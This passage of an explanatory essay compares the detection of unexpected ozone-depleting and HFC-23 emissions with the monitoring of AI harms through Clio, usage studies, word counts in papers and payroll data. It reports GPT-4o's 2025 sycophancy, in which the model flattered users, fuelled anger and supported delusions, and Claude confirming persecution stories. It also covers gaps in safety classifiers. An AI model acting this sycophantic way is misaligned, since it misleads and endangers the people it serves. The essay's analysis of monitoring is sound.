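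The evidence for high losses is stronger for other chemicals. Emissions of CFC-113, CFC-114 and 1,1,1-trichloroethane have also been higher than expected, and very little of these substances should remain in old equipment, so current production is the obvious source. Scientists divided emissions of feedstocks other than carbon tetrachloride by the production governments had reported, and got losses of 2 to 4 per cent. The figure of 3.6 per cent, which came later from a separate bottom-up estimate, falls within that range.

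Reimann and colleagues then projected how the leaks would affect the ozone layer. If losses continue at present rates, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level, the usual benchmark for recovery, in 2073. If losses had dropped to 0.5 per cent in 2024, recovery would come in 2066. The higher losses therefore delay recovery by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11 years depending on how fast production grows. Eliminating the last 0.5 per cent would bring recovery forward by only one more year.

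The forecast depends on how much the industry grows. In the main scenario, carbon tetrachloride production rises by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then stays level. If production of all the feedstocks kept growing until 2050 as it has over the past decade, the delay would be well over 10 years. The loss rate for halon-1301, a feedstock for an insecticide and pharmaceuticals, is also uncertain. One analysis suggested 26 per cent instead of 3.6, which would add 4 years to the delay.

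Some leaks are still hard to explain. In *Impact of leakage during HFC-125 production*, Western, Bourguet and colleagues (2025) used archived air to trace emissions of HCFC-123 and HCFC-124, which both form during production of the refrigerant HFC-125. A leak equal to about 1 per cent of HFC-125 production could account for the whole global rise in HCFC-124. But emissions from western Europe, the United States and the measured part of East Asia have fallen or stayed level since 2015, so at least some of the increase must have come from elsewhere.

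Emissions of five little-used CFCs increased between 2010 and 2020, according to *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing*, a news report from the ETH Board, which oversees Empa. Leaks from HFC production may explain part of the rise in three of them. Martin Vollmer said that he and his colleagues knew of no current process that would produce the other two, CFC-13 and CFC-112a.

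### HFC-23 and the missing reductions

Governments did record emissions of HFC-23, and they had reported large cuts. Over a century, this gas warms the climate 12,690 times as strongly as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Nearly all of it is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and plants can capture and incinerate it. A United Nations carbon-credit scheme paid plants in developing countries to do so until 2014. China then reported eliminating 45 per cent of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017, and India ordered its producers to burn the gas from October 2016.

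Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to 2.4 Gg a year. Measurements at five AGAGE stations implied that 2017 emissions were 12.5 Gg higher than that, and in 2018 emissions reached a record 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg. The likely explanations were that plants had not made all the reported cuts, that unreported plants were making HCFC-22 and venting the by-product, or both.

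Atmospheric lifetime complicated the CFC-11 estimates but matters little for HFC-23, which lasts about 228 years, so almost everything that plants emit stays in the air. One ppt of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12.4 Gg. In 2023 the concentration rose by 0.97 ppt to 36.8 ppt, a net increase of 12 Gg. Natural destruction removed about 2 Gg that year, so emissions must have been about 14 Gg.

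The full calculation gives 14.2 ± 0.7 Gg, according to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), which the treaty's members requested. This was 16 per cent below the 2018–2019 peak but still 11.4 to 12.8 Gg more than expected from official reports. From 1995 to 2014, atmospheric estimates and those based on official reports had differed by an average of only 0.7 Gg a year, so a fault in the atmospheric method is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared suddenly in 2015.

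The panel could not explain the gap. Reactions in the air turn other gases into HFC-23, but they produce at most about 0.2 Gg a year. Some of the reported destruction must have happened, because it exceeded the gap by about 4 Gg a year on average between 2015 and 2019. Eastern China emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023, while the Chinese government reported 0.9 Gg for the whole country. That difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap.

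No one knows where most of the remainder comes from. The regions with measurements account for only 43 per cent of global emissions, and there are no recent atmospheric estimates for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina, all of which report generating HFC-23.

Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required the countries that ratified it to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", a phrase open to interpretation. Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, said that the amounts countries report as destroyed are "taken at the face value" and that no cases of non-compliance were under investigation, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* (2025). According to UNEP, the treaty's members later invited countries to report their HFC-23 figures for 2025 and to examine the sources of their emissions.

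## Searching AI companies' usage data for unexpected patterns

Vollmer's team could trace HCFC-132b back to the 1990s because other people had kept old air samples. AI companies also keep records of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer or do. These usage data are the most direct evidence of how people use AI and of what goes wrong. But the records are private, and a large company handles millions of messages a day, far too many for staff to read.

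In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a way round this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explained in *Clio* (2024) that tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for". With their tool, Clio, AI models read the conversations and human analysts see only the broad patterns. The researchers hoped to find unexpected patterns.

### How Clio sorts conversations

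An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and a question, usually what task the user wants done. A small, cheap model, instructed to leave out names and other private details, answers the question in a short summary of each conversation.

A second program turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

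A larger model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model removes any description that could identify a person or a small organisation. Claude then arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under a few dozen broad headings. The analyst sees each group's title, description and size, but never the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

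Companies also use classifiers, programs that check each conversation against a list of known harms. A good classifier can pick out a single dangerous conversation among millions, but only if somebody has put that danger on the list. Clio doesn't need a list, but an analyst has to choose what to ask about the conversations. If the analyst asks only about tasks, a conversation in which someone gets extravagant praise for a bad business plan will be grouped with others about business plans, and the results won't show the praise. AGAGE's Medusa instruments have a similar limit because they record only chosen fragments.

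### What Clio turned up

The researchers ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024. Most of what they found was harmless, such as a group of people who wanted help interpreting their dreams and another working on traffic models.

When Anthropic's safety team uses the tool, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. The team noticed that many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. The team also found a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

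Nobody had told Clio to look for any of this, but Anthropic's rules already prohibited coordinated abuse and resale, so the staff had found new offenders rather than a new kind of harm. The CFC-11 discovery was likewise an unexpected violation of an existing rule. The team also used Clio to watch for unknown harms after Claude became able to operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. They acted against accounts in both cases but reported no unfamiliar type of harm. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic doesn't allow.

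Clio revealed more about the company's own classifiers. The researchers had a model score conversations for how worrying they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. To find such misses, someone has to examine conversations that the classifiers didn't flag.

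To test Clio, the researchers checked samples of its output by hand and ran it on about 39,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew.

| What they checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Titles of groups of ordinary conversations | 99% |
| Titles of groups of conversations flagged as harmful | 96% |
| Placing of conversations in groups | 97% |
| Topics of invented ordinary conversations (20 topics) | 94% |
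| Topics of invented harmful conversations (18 topics) | 84% |

The score is lowest for harmful material, the category that matters most for safety. The researchers attribute part of the gap to overlapping topics and to Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material. All these figures come from questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers not to cite them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original paper did not test.

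Clio is also unsuitable for finding rare events, as its designers acknowledge. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, something that happened once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. That is too few to form a group, so Clio would discard those conversations or include them in a larger group.

Clio also does not produce a baseline by itself. According to Anthropic's appendix, two runs on the same data give different groups, so a group that seems to have grown may only have different boundaries. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Analysts who use Clio to find a new problem therefore have to define it, then count it the same way in every later sample.

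### Questions chosen beforehand

Most later studies began with fixed categories. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Claude was weakening people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. The team defined three dangers in advance: a conversation might distort the user's view of reality, the user might leave moral judgements to Claude, or the user might let Claude make personal decisions that should reflect the user's own values. The team took 1.5 million conversations from mid-December 2025, used a small model to discard the irrelevant ones, and had a larger model rate the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

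The most common severe danger was a distorted view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. The estimate is rough. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

The researchers then used Clio's method to group the conversations within each category, and this time they found things they had not specified. Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in capital letters. It had written users' romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The category for users who treated Claude as an authority also contained people who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". The researchers attributed this to an imperfect classifier,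 but they also had no category for this pattern.

The team also wanted to know whether the problem was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so it used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. The share of these with moderate or severe danger rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, which was roughly when two new models were released.

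However, the rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and troubled conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. A random sample from 2024 would have helped to settle this, but Anthropic had not kept one.

OpenAI has also mostly counted things it already knew to look for. Its large 2025 study of ChatGPT usage sorted messages into categories the researchers had set in advance. According to a blog post, *How Are We Really Using AI?* (2025), 67 per cent of requests for writing help were to modify existing text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also relied on preset classifiers, which the researchers ran on conversations from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and from a random comparison group. But they also linked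 the heavy users' conversations to survey answers, which gave them evidence that chat records alone could not provide.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with some 800 million weekly users, this would be about 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI had chosen all three categories beforehand and consulted clinicians about them.

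OpenAI warned that such rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Per million users, it would flag 630 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would then report a rate of 0.16 per cent, more than double the true rate of 0.07 per cent.

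A single estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone ill, because any population that large includes people in distress. Answering that question would require figures from earlier years or evidence from outside the chats, such as psychiatric records. OpenAI cautioned that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its methods will change. A company could measure the effect of such a change by running its old and new classifiers on the same conversations, much as Shanklin ran the two Dobson instruments side by side at Halley.

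Anthropic's Economic Index is the nearest thing to a regular series, but it measures economic activity, not harm. It tracks how people use Claude for work, a subject the company chose. The first edition drew on about a million conversations from seven days, and the company planned to repeat it every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Repeating the measurements allows Anthropic to compare new results with a baseline. In the fifth report, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of use, adjusted for population, in February 2026, up from 45 per cent the previous November, PPC Land reported.

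Other studies from 2026 also began with a chosen subject. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, using a framework its researchers had devised. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 per cent of the American ones concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent. A simple random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about five of these, too few to reveal a trend.

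Outsiders have also used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions and the tool grouped the answers. Stanford's researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, although earlier work had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. This result was unexpected, but it answered a question the researchers had chosen to ask. The teams' runs also revealed groups of users who were breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company passed these findings to its safety staff.

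The pilot showed how easily the wording of a question can skew the results. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in every conversation, it will always find something, however trivial. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had made them misleading. The tool's instructions also favour titles that clearly describe harm, so a group of people who received ordinary legal guidance may get the label "uncredentialed legal advice". Alarming titles are worth investigating, but they are weak evidence that a harm is common.

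### The flattery that OpenAI's tests missed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive decisions and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

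OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained how the company's checks had failed. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide. Expert staff tried the model, and a small number of ordinary users received it in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions.

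The formal test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures and released the model.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It partly measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started training the model on the same kind of rating. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the training probably made the model more agreeable, which would have looked like an improvement in the test. OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar bias in users' ratings of Claude, with a thumbs up more common than usual for conversations that risked distorting the users' beliefs or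 judgement.

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a hazard. Its staff had been discussing it in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for its models included a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had not made measuring sycophancy a condition of release.

OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem. It watched "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode is weak evidence for automated monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't separate what it learned from usage data from what it learned from complaints, and according to VentureBeat, the withdrawal followed widespread reports of flattery.

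Three days is much less than the five years it took to detect the new CFC-11 emissions. But this change reached everybody within two days, so people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. If the same shift had been spread over a year of small updates, users couldn't have made that comparison, and only a measurement repeated throughout the year would have shown the shift.

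OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests. It also said that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The company could have seen that change in its usage data as it happened, which would have given it a reason to test for sycophancy sooner.

### Company control, deleted data and privacy

All these studies depend on companies that have an interest in the results. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that AI researchers complain the companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Anthropic's researchers accept part of the criticism. They wrote in 2024 that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data even when publishing it would serve the public.

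Anthropic did publish the unflattering results about disempowerment, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint but doesn't show what it or other companies have held back. The pilot is a stronger reply because its contracts let the outside teams publish inconvenient findings and limited Anthropic's objections to privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups it reviewed, mostly to avoid explaining how users had got round its safeguards, and gave the teams a reason each time. But it picked teams it already knew, ran every analysis itself and had the final say on which data to share. The pilot also excluded business customers.

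Each company also sees only its own users' activity, so someone who spreads a harmful project across several companies' chatbots may look harmless to each company. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifier so that other companies could make the same measurements, but this helps only if those companies use them.

Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users for their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, after a program on the donors' own devices had removed names and contact details. A complete history can show how one person's use changes, whereas Sharma's team could examine only single conversations. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, brings together real conversations on a public platform. Both projects are open to selection bias, because people who agree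 to share their chats may differ from those who don't. Anthropic found that questions that worked on WildChat, a public collection, sometimes gave misleading results on Claude's users. Some researchers would prefer laws that require companies to share data.

Deletion is a harder problem. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time, and under agreements with some business customers it stores nothing. These agreements protect the customers' secrets but make misuse harder to detect, for instance when criminals steal a customer's login details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) sets out a compromise in which the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

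That system is meant to catch misuse and won't create a shared record for research. A company could instead delete the conversations but keep the yearly counts. The counts would give it a baseline for questions it had already asked, but it couldn't return to the old conversations with a new question, the way Vollmer's team returned to the tanks from Cape Grim.

Keeping more data would increase the risk to privacy, and people tell chatbots private things. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT for health advice and 27 per cent for mental health support. Their views on how companies may use conversations depended largely on consent and anonymity.

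Anthropic replies that analysts never need to see the conversations. In its 2024 test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. An AI model checked for private information, but it had scored 98 per cent on a separate set of test cases. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and the team could not.

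In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered private details from invented medical conversations. They argue that the audit did not rule out such attacks and that only formal mathematical guarantees would be adequate. Anthropic considers such an attack on its live system possible but impractical.

The Imperial team linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. This exposed no user, but Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of people in a group. The change will protect privacy, but it will also make a harm that affects a few dozen people less likely to appear in the results that outsiders receive. The safety team's searches have no minimum, but only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

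## Traces of AI in records kept for other purposes

Only AI companies can search their own logs, but people who use AI also leave traces in records that other organisations keep for unrelated reasons, such as records of published papers, job applications and conversations with doctors. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a record that began years earlier provides a baseline, much as the tanks of old air did for HCFC-132b.

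Researchers have looked for effects of AI in medical abstracts, payroll data and psychiatric notes. They all knew about ChatGPT beforehand, so none of these studies was a complete surprise. Word counts in the abstracts would still have shown a change to someone who had never heard of ChatGPT, but the payroll and psychiatric studies worked only because someone had already decided what to look for.

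### Counting excess words

During the Covid pandemic, statisticians estimated its toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts of research papers from PubMed, a US government index of biomedical literature, and calculated the share that contained a given word in each year from 2010 to 2024.

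They then projected what that share would have been in 2024 if the earlier trend had continued:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here *p* is the observed share in each year and *q* is the expected share in 2024. Suppose 10 per cent of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 11 per cent in 2022. The formula adds two more years of the same growth and gives 13 per cent. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps its expected share at the 2022 level, which avoids exaggerating the excess. The team left 2023 out of the projection because AI might already have affected that year's abstracts.

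Two measures compare the observed share in 2024, *p*, with the expected one:

excess gap: *δ* = *p* − *q*

excess ratio: *r* = *p* / *q*

The ratio is a better measure of change for rare words, and the gap is better for common ones. A word that rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent of abstracts is ten times as frequent, but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points. For a word that rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the ratio is just 1.2, but the gap is equal to a tenth of all abstracts.

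The study's most famous result was the ratio of 28 for "delves". "Potential" had a gap of 0.052, meaning that the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so the gap amounts to roughly 78,000 extra abstracts containing the word. If AI caused the excess, it processed at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts.

Counting a single word misses every AI-edited abstract that doesn't contain it, so Kobak and colleagues counted groups of words. For abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words, they found a gap of 13.6 points. Ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave a gap of 13.4 points. The two lists had no words in common, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of words. The average, 13.5 per cent, is a lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that AI had helped to write or edit.

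### Would the record have raised the alarm by itself?

Researchers had already noticed some of these words. One had reported that "intricate" and "meticulously" doubled in frequency in 2023, and others had listed words that language models favour. Kobak's team checked all 26,700 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024, instead of starting from such a list. They ran the same procedure on every year back to 2013.

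In the earlier years, the excess words reflected real events. "Ebola" stood out in 2015 and "zika" in 2017. The number of excess words reached 190 in 2021, during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. The team sorted the excess words from all years by whether they concerned a paper's subject or its style, without looking at which year each word came from. Nearly all the pandemic words, such as "remdesivir", concerned subject, while nearly all the 2024 words concerned style. Two-thirds of those style words were verbs.

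Someone who ran this search without knowing about ChatGPT would therefore have found that scientists had abruptly changed how they wrote, whatever their subject, which makes the method close to untargeted detection. They would have needed other evidence to work out the cause, chiefly the date of the change and the new wording's resemblance to text that language models produce. The method can't distinguish an author who used AI from one who picked up the vocabulary by reading other people's AI-edited papers.

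Tracking sudden rises in word use also raises false alarms, much as NOAA's flasks contaminated some samples. When a journal begins to print a copyright notice at the end of its abstracts, the words in that notice suddenly become more common. The team wrote more than 100 rules to remove such text and cleaned about 287,000 abstracts. "Mitogenome" was an excess word in 2016 mostly because of a single journal. If the system had raised alarms automatically, a person would have had to check what set them off.

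### From 13.5 per cent of abstracts to 89 per cent of papers

A lower bound can be far below the true value. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improved the method and applied it to nearly 1.2 million complete papers from PubMed Central, an open-access archive. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to the end of 2025.

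Their example is the word "these". It appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, and the trend predicted 33 per cent, a gap of 17 points. But a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. If AI edited one of those, the word adds nothing to the gap. Let *β* be the share of abstracts that AI helped to write and *u* the share of those that contain the word. Then

*p* = (1 − *β*) × *q* + *β* × *u*

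and so

*β* = (*p* − *q*) / (*u* − *q*)

Nobody can observe *u* directly, but it can't exceed 1. Putting in 1 gives the smallest possible value of *β*:

*β* ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

At least a quarter of abstracts had therefore had help from AI, compared with 17 per cent by the older calculation.

The bound is close to the true figure if *u* is close to 1, which happens when researchers count a group of words so large that almost every AI-edited text contains at least one. But if the group is too large, almost every human text contains one as well. When the expected share is 99 per cent, the formula divides by 0.01, and an error of half a point in the observed share changes the answer by 50 points. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded the unstable ones and used the highest remaining bound as their estimate.

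| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures for full papers are higher because a paper counts if even one paragraph was edited with AI. They don't mean that AI wrote 89 per cent of the text. In random 255-word excerpts, the December estimate was 68 per cent for the discussion section, where authors interpret their results, and 32 per cent for the methods section.

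For 2024, the new estimate for abstracts is more than double the old bound of 13.5 per cent. The two studies used different collections of papers, but Holzwarth's team attributes most of the difference to the method. As with CFC-11 emissions, the increase from year to year is much harder to dispute than the level, which depends heavily on assumptions. In simulated data, the new method came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. A publisher's survey in mid-2025 also found that over 70 per cent of respondents used AI to help them write.

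A simulation can't test whether the old trends still describe how people would write without AI. Some authors now avoid words such as "delves" because readers associate them with chatbots, and others may have picked up the chatbots' style. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which looked for excess vocabulary in Korean, cautions that changes in word use are not a calibrated measure of how much AI people use. The problem will get worse, because the baseline ends in 2022 and nobody can extend it with new papers known to be free of AI.

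### Use is not harm

Counting excess words does not distinguish a researcher in Seoul who asks a chatbot to correct her English from a company that sells fabricated studies. In 2025 the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was 85 per cent for South Korea and 28 per cent for Britain. It was 37 per cent for countries where most people speak English natively and 72 per cent for the rest. This pattern suggests that many researchers use AI for help with English, which is mostly a benefit, though native speakers may also be better at deleting the phrases that reveal AI use.

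Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that invented references have become more common, and they fear that faster writing will overload reviewers and make scientists' reasoning more alike. None of this evidence comes from the word counts. To detect invented references, someone has to check whether the cited papers exist, just as someone had to measure ozone to find the ozone hole.

A record of AI use still helps anyone studying a suspected harm, because it shows when exposure began and lets them compare countries or journals that use AI more with those that use it less. If invented references increased only where AI-assisted writing did, that would be evidence that AI was the cause.

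### Young workers in the payroll data

A fall in the number of young people with jobs is much closer to a harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such a fall in jobs that AI can do, using the records of ADP, a company that handles the pay of about one in six American workers. ADP keeps the records so that its customers can pay their staff.

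The researchers kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, because a large employer switching to ADP would otherwise have looked like a hiring boom. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They then ranked occupations by an existing estimate of how susceptible their tasks are to language models, divided the ranking into five groups, and tracked the number of employees of each age in each group. Software development and customer service rank high, and nursing assistance ranks low.

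In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The estimate excludes changes that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as equal cuts to every department, and counts only differences between more and less exposed jobs within the firm. In a revised version that November, they put the fall at 16 per cent.

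The current headline figure is 19 per cent, from the revision of August 2026, but it measures something simpler. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, compared the two most exposed groups of occupations with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the first and grew by about 10 per cent in the second. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would now be 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, and

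1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15 per cent, so the gap has widened. The figures 13, 16 and 19 do not form one series.

This is barely visible in the totals. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Older workers in exposed jobs did about as well as older workers elsewhere. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, so there were few dismissals to attract attention.

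The main official survey of American households includes too few people to reliably show such a pattern in a small group. It covers at most about 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, whereas the payroll sample in the original study had at least 250,000 people aged 22 to 25 alone.

The researchers already suspected AI when they analysed the payroll data. By August 2025 newspapers had been asking for months whether AI was taking graduates' jobs, and technology executives had predicted that it would. The researchers therefore sorted occupations by exposure to AI, which reduced thousands of noisy trends to one clear comparison. An undirected search would have been much harder. The sample contains more than 730 occupations, each divided into six age groups, which makes over 4,000 separate trends. If a search flagged only changes so large that chance would produce them one time in a hundred,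 it would still raise more than 40 false alarms each time it was run.

### The dispute over the cause

The best-known objection is that young workers' difficulties came from higher interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argued that this shock was the most plausible explanation. They found that employment in AI-exposed jobs had started to fall months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other critics blamed excessive hiring by technology firms, remote work or distortions left by the pandemic.

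The Stanford researchers answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that AI-exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on rates and has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations by sensitivity to rates, and in both halves young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average. Their data on sensitivity were coarse and did not distinguish young workers from old ones, so this test is useful but not decisive.

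With controls for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier falls were probably at least partly due to something else. This makes their case more believable, because ChatGPT was new in early 2023 and it would be odd if employers had cut back on junior staff within weeks. The later timing also weakens the argument from interest rates, because the gap has kept widening for nearly three years since the Federal Reserve stopped raising rates.

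Over-hiring is also a poor explanation for the whole pattern. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers' position in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones, had also already returned to about its pre-pandemic level, so a correction of earlier over-hiring should have stopped around that point.

Some weaknesses have become more serious, though, and the authors list them openly in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision:

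- The gap shrinks when they allow for the education that each occupation requires. Either education is the real cause or AI affects exactly the jobs that rely on book learning, and the data can't say which.
- Exposed and less exposed occupations had already begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample contains too many large firms and too many AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy.
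- After the team improved the way it matched job titles to occupations, the estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to technical choices.

In the same revision, the authors stopped using the firm-controlled estimate, the result that made the study famous, as their headline, on the grounds that the simple comparison requires no modelling choices. That is true, but the simple comparison also does not control for any of the rival causes.

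Other researchers' results are mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a Danish study that found the same pattern by age but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were responsible, the pattern should have been strongest at the firms that encouraged its use. A US study did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. A third study found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring, although the gap in the ADP data persists after controlling for remote work.

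There is good evidence that young people in AI-exposed jobs have fallen behind others their age at the firms ADP serves, and that interest rates alone did not cause it. How much AI contributed is still unknown. The researchers compare young workers with older ones in the same jobs and with young ones in other jobs, the same kind of reasoning Montzka's team applied to the gases in its Hawaiian flasks. But they have no counterpart to the carbon tetrachloride that later tied the CFC-11 to new production, and when a firm never advertises a vacancy, there is no record of why.

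The dispute did lead to regular measurement. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm launched a public dashboard that updates the main employment trends every month, so people can check whether the gap is closing without waiting for the next paper. The dashboard covers about 25,000 firms, and the lab warns that they don't represent the whole labour market.

### Chatbots in psychiatric notes

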